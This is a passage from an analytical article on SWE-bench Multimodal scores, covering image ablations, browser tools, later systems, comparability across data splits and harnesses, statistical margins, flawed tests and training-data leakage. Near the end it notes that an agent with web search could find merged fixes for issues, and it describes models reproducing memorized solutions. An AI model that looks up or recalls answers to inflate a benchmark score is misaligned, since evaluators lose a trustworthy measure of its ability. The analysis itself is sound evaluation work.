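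For SWE-agent JS with Claude, removing the images halved the resolved rate on tasks where annotators had judged them necessary, from 17.6% to 8.8%. On the other tasks, it doubled the rate, from 11.1% to 22.2%. The paper gives only percentages, but they fit groups of 68 and 27 tasks. If those are the group sizes, the agent resolved 12 tasks with images and six without in the larger group, and three with images and six without in the smaller one.

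The first change is what one would expect if the agent could use the pictures. The second might mean that unnecessary images distracted it, though three tasks are too few to tell. For retrieval, by contrast, removing the images lowered the score by three to four points in both groups.

The results were similar for the annotators' other question, whether an image contained more than text. Removing images lowered SWE-agent JS's score from 13.0% to 8.7% on issues where the image contained more than text, but left it at 23.1% on the rest.

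These runs measure how much the models gained from the images, not how much the need for vision held them back. A model that could not understand images at all would score the same with and without them, even if poor vision were its main problem. A more useful comparison is between tasks that need images and tasks that don't, with the images provided in both cases. If vision were the main obstacle, the tasks that need images should be harder. SWE-agent JS did better on them (17.6% against 11.1%), and retrieval did about equally well on both groups (12.4% and 11.9%). The groups are small, but together with the low JavaScript scores in Multi-SWE-bench, these results suggest that the language, the unfamiliar codebases and the larger fixes account for more of the difficulty than the images do.

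### Browser and screenshot tools

SWE-agent M lets the model open a web page in Chrome, take screenshots and look at them. In principle, the model can reproduce a visual bug, edit the code and check whether the page now looks right. GPT-4o used the tools this way in 38% of development tasks, building a page and taking an average of 7.5 screenshots each time.

Because of all this checking, almost three times as many runs hit their cost limit as with SWE-agent JS, which has no browser. On the development split, the tools helped GPT-4o but hurt Claude. Among the patches that GPT-4o submitted before hitting the limit, 19.6% were correct with the tools, compared with 10.4% for SWE-agent JS without images. A developer who has to review each patch would value that improvement, but the two setups differ in both tools and images, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the tools contributed.

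On the test split, GPT-4o scored 9.2% with SWE-agent JS, which has a JavaScript linter, and 12.2% with SWE-agent M, which also has a browser, a gain of about 15 tasks. But SWE-agent Base, which has neither tool, scored 12.0%, so the browser may only have made up for a loss that came with the linter. With Claude, SWE-agent M scored lowest of the three and cost twice as much per task as Base.

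## What later systems scored, and which scores can be compared

In 2025, new agent systems solved about a third of the test split, almost three times the best rate of 2024. In 2026, Anthropic reported scores of up to 59%, but it used the development split, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Systems that use images and browsers

*CodeV* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns images into text before attempting a repair. A vision model describes each image in detail and summarizes the issue, and these texts go to the model that writes the patch. Zhang and colleagues tested CodeV mainly on Visual SWE-bench, their own set of Python issues with images. This avoids the complication of switching from Python to JavaScript, but the results cannot be compared with scores on SWE-bench Multimodal.

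Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Fixing*, built GUIRepair, which adds two visual steps to a pipeline. Before the repair, a model reads the project's documentation and writes a small program that should reproduce the bug in the picture. After the repair, GUIRepair runs this program on the patched code and checks an image of the result to see whether the bug is gone. With GPT-4o, it solved 157 of the 517 test tasks, compared with 63 for SWE-agent M using GPT-4o in 2024. Most of that improvement probably came from the software around the model. The result is also further evidence that pipelines are not inherently worse than agents that choose their own steps.

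OpenHands-Versa, the system in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, takes the free-roaming approach. It extends OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose browser gave the model only a text version of each page. The new browser adds a screenshot with a labeled box around each button, link and text field, so the model can identify the one to click. Screenshots take up a lot of the model's limited input, so the software keeps only the most recent ones. The agent can also search the web and read files such as PDFs, and it regularly receives a fixed prompt to review its progress and plan ahead.

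With Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands-Versa solved 34.4% of the test split. It had no JavaScript linter or other tools made for this benchmark.

| System | Test tasks solved | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent M, GPT-4o (2024) | 63 | 12.2% |
| Agentless-Lite | 131 | 25.3% |
| GUIRepair, GPT-4o | 157 | 30.4% |
| GUIRepair, o4-mini | 175 | 33.8% |
| OpenHands-Versa, Claude Sonnet 4 | 178 | 34.4% |

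OpenHands-Versa's lead over Agentless-Lite is too large to be chance, but the browser may not be the reason. The two systems used different models, and Agentless-Lite's score came from the leaderboard. The OpenHands-Versa paper describes its changes as improving browsing and information access while "maintaining" the coding ability of OpenHands, which suggests that the visual browser added little on this benchmark. OpenHands-Versa and the better GUIRepair result differ by only three tasks.

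### How comparable the test-split scores are

The SWE-bench team's service grades all sb-cli submissions the same way, because it runs the hidden tests itself and submitters can't leave any out. But it grades only the patches, so developers can still use different models, spend different amounts per task, or generate many candidate patches before submitting one.

The number of tasks can also change a score. SWE-bench still describes the benchmark as having 517 issues, but its leaderboard lists 480. OpenHands-Versa's 178 solved tasks are 34.4% of 517 but would be 37.1% of 480, if all 178 were in the smaller set. A new entry could therefore score almost three points higher without solving more tasks.

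### Anthropic's results on the development split

Anthropic has published the most scores for recent models. The table combines results from three of its 2026 system cards, one for Claude Mythos Preview, one for Claude Opus 4.8, and one for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Multimodal and Multilingual scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 come from Seawork's blog post *Claude Opus 5 for Coding* (2026), which reproduces figures from Anthropic's Opus 5 card.

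| Model | Multimodal, development split | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 77.8% | 53.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 80.5% | 64.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.4% | 84.4% | 69.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.0% | 87.3% | 77.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 54.9% | 92.2% | 80.3% |
| Fable 5 | 54.1% | 86.6% | 80.0% |
| Opus 5 | 59.4% | 89.5% | 79.2% |

Anthropic's comparison tables include models from OpenAI and Google but give no Multimodal scores for them. The tables therefore show Anthropic's own progress on the benchmark, but not how its competitors would perform.

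Anthropic runs these tests on its own harness, which it built from the public development split. Without the react-pdf task that Anthropic dropped, 101 tasks remain. Besides leaving out that task and the unstable react-pdf tests, Anthropic made two changes, which it lists in the Mythos Preview card:

- It changed how the test software for Chart.js, p5.js and marked reports results, so that a program can read them. The tests themselves and the rules for passing stayed the same.
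- It downloaded every image in the issues once, checked it, and inserted it directly into the problem statement.

These changes seem reasonable and probably affect scores only slightly. Inserting the images means a model cannot miss one because of a broken link or because it never opened the file. However, the list covers only grading and images, not which tools the model had or whether it could open the patched page in a browser.

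The harness may also have changed over time. For Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, Anthropic refers readers to a description in its Opus 4.7 card, but the Opus 5 card has a separate harness appendix. Such details can affect scores considerably. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a different benchmark that tests command-line work, Anthropic first reported 74.6% for Opus 4.8, then 82.7% twelve days later, after switching to a harness that timed out less often.

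### Choosing the right 2024 baseline

Opus 5 scored 59.4% on the development split, 43 percentage points above the nearest baseline there, which is 16.0% from SWE-agent JS with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 12.2% headline result from 2024 is not directly comparable because it comes from the test split.

The choice of split matters more for some systems than others. Yang and colleagues ran four combinations of system and model on both splits, and all four did better on the development split:

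| System and model | Development split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent JS, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent JS, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| Retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| Retrieval, GPT-4o | 10.0% | 6.0% |

The development projects have smaller codebases, and the researchers had tuned their systems on these tasks. The ratio between development and test scores varies too much to convert one into the other reliably. For example, we can't tell which system is better from Opus 4.7's 34.5% on the development split and OpenHands-Versa's 34.4% on the test split.

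Even the improvement over 16.0% reflects different software and probably more computation per task, as well as better models. The 2024 agents had to stop when they reached a cost limit, whereas Anthropic ran its models at maximum reasoning effort.

### Which gaps between models mean something

With 101 tasks, each task is worth almost exactly one percentage point. The uncertainty that comes from having so few tasks is roughly:

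standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the resolved rate and n is the number of tasks. A score of 59% on 101 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ten points either way, so a model with that score might score anywhere from 49% to 69% on a much larger set of similar tasks.

Anthropic's scores are averages of five runs, which reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs. Mythos Preview's runs ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%, or from 57 to 62 solved tasks, so its average should be accurate to within about two points for these 101 tasks. Repeating the runs doesn't make the tasks more representative. The tasks all come from five projects, and two of those, Calypso and Chart.js, supply about 60% of them.

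The models took the same 101 tasks, which makes the comparison more precise because only tasks that one model solved and the other failed affect the gap between their scores. If two models disagreed on 20 tasks, a gap of about nine points would be convincing. If they had taken separate sets of 101 tasks, a gap near the middle of the scale would have to be about 14 points. Anthropic does not publish the task-by-task results needed to calculate the threshold properly.

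By either standard, the 21-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and the 32-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are real. The 11-point improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is probably real too. But the four highest scores in the table, from 54.1% to 59.4%, are too close to rank.

Mythos 5 scored four points lower than Mythos Preview on Multimodal, although it did better on Multilingual, Pro and Verified. Random variation between runs would rarely produce a gap that large between two five-run averages, so either Mythos 5 is slightly worse at these tasks or the harness changed between the two tests.

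Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass some requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives this as the reason for Fable 5's slightly lower scores on some benchmarks. The two differ by less than a point on Multimodal but by almost six points on Multilingual, so the safeguards seem to have little effect on the Multimodal results.

### Why the same models do better on Multilingual

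Opus 5 solves 89.5% of Multilingual tasks and 59.4% of Multimodal tasks. For Opus 4.8 the gap is even wider, at 46 points.

JavaScript is an unlikely explanation, since Multilingual includes it, but the overall Multilingual score does not rule it out. Only 43 of the 300 Multilingual tasks are in JavaScript or TypeScript, and Mythos 5 failed about 23 of the 300. In the extreme case where all 23 failures were among those 43 tasks, it would have solved only 47% of them, which is lower than its Multimodal score. A breakdown by language would show how many of the failures were in JavaScript or TypeScript.

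Images are the most obvious difference between the benchmarks, and annotators judged them necessary for most tasks. In 2024, however, removing them lowered agents' scores by only about three points. The 2026 models might depend on images more, because understanding an image better helps only if the model can also fix the code. The cards do not report a run without images, which would test this.

Anthropic's results on CharXiv Reasoning, which asks questions about charts from scientific papers, hint that reading images may not be the main obstacle in Multimodal. Without tools, Opus 4.6 scored 61.5%, Opus 4.8 scored 80.5%, and Mythos Preview scored about 86%. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the CharXiv score rose 19 points and the Multimodal score rose 11. Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the CharXiv score rose only about six points, but the Multimodal score rose 21. If reading images were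 the main obstacle, one might expect the larger Multimodal gain to come with the larger CharXiv gain. This is weak evidence, since a chart in a paper is quite different from a screenshot of a broken web page.

**Vague issues and strict tests.** A model can also fail because the tests demand something that the issue never mentions, or because they accept only the developers' way of fixing it. Two audits found that such problems are common in related benchmarks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

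| Main flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check behavior that the issue does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500 in Verified.

One of OpenAI's examples comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. This task passed both SWE-bench's filter and the human review for Verified, so SWE-bench Multimodal probably contains similar tasks.

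OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, while human engineers identified 249.

Neither audit covered SWE-bench Multimodal, and nobody seems to have published a similar one for it. If 30% of its tasks were also broken and no model could pass them, Opus 5 would have solved about 85% of the valid tasks, close to its Multilingual score. Opus 4.8 would have solved only 55%, still far below its 84.4% on Multilingual. Flawed tests could therefore explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks for the newest models, but much less for earlier ones.

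Anthropic's results also limit how many tasks can be impossible. Mythos Preview solved 62 tasks in its best run, so at most 39 can have tests that no model passes. Opus 4.8 failed about 62 tasks in an average run, so at least 23 of those failures were on tasks that Mythos Preview solved.

The assumption that models fail every broken task is also too strong. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on Pro, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks were broken and unsolvable. Some of the flaws OpenAI found make tasks easier, because the tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The same could happen in Multimodal, where many tasks have few or no pass-to-pass tests.

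The Chart.js tasks would be a good place to start an audit because they use screenshot tests. If models often failed these tasks with charts that a person would accept, that would be direct evidence that the tests are too strict.

Multimodal fixes tend to be larger than those in the original SWE-bench, and annotators expected them to take longer. The models' Multimodal scores rise broadly in line with their scores on SWE-bench Pro, which has long, multi-file tasks and does not require images. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, for example, the Pro score rose by 26 points and the Multimodal score by 32. This is consistent with general coding ability explaining much of the progress, although models often improve at many things at once.

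### Could the models have seen the solutions?

The fixes for all 619 tasks are in merged pull requests that are public on GitHub, a major source of training data. The dataset also includes the solutions and tests for the development split. It omits the solutions for the test split, but this only makes them less convenient to find.

Yang and colleagues checked for leakage by comparing each model's results on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. SWE-agent M with GPT-4o did better on the later tasks, whose solutions the model could not have seen in training. This is mildly reassuring, but few tasks fall after the cutoff, and with a success rate of around 12%, one or two lucky results could reverse the comparison.

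Nobody can repeat this check with the latest models, because every task is old enough for its solution to be in their training data. The benchmark's tasks end in 2024, and Anthropic gives knowledge cutoffs of May 2026 for Opus 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1.

The best evidence that models do memorize such solutions comes from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to make them reveal details they should not know. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the developers' fix or exact wording from the issue for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the version of Django that introduced it.

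This evidence comes from Python tasks, and leakage could be more or less severe in Multimodal. Multimodal's projects are also popular and public, so their code has probably been in many training sets. But Opus 4.6 failed almost three-quarters of the development tasks long after their solutions had become public, so exposure alone does not guarantee success.

Anthropic has tested for memorization on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, but not on Multimodal. For the Mythos Preview card, a Claude model compared each patch with the developers' fix and estimated the probability that the patch was memorized. The comparison excluded similarities that any competent solution would share. When Anthropic removed every task with a probability above 0.7, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. In the cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, Anthropic refers to this analysis directly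 after listing all four SWE-bench scores, so readers could think it covered Multimodal too.

Anthropic removes training examples that contain images from its multimodal evaluations. It finds them with perceptual hashes, image fingerprints that can match copies even after small changes. If applied to SWE-bench Multimodal, this filter could remove a copy of an issue page with its screenshot. It would not remove the project's later source code, which contains the fix but no screenshot.

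An agent with web access could find a fix without having memorized it, because a search for the issue's title could lead to the merged pull request. OpenHands-Versa has both a search tool and a browser, so its score is meaningful only if the agent did not look up fixes. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Anthropic blocks websites known to contain the answers. For SWE-bench Multimodal, a similar block on each project's GitHub pages would stop agents from reaching the merged pull requests.
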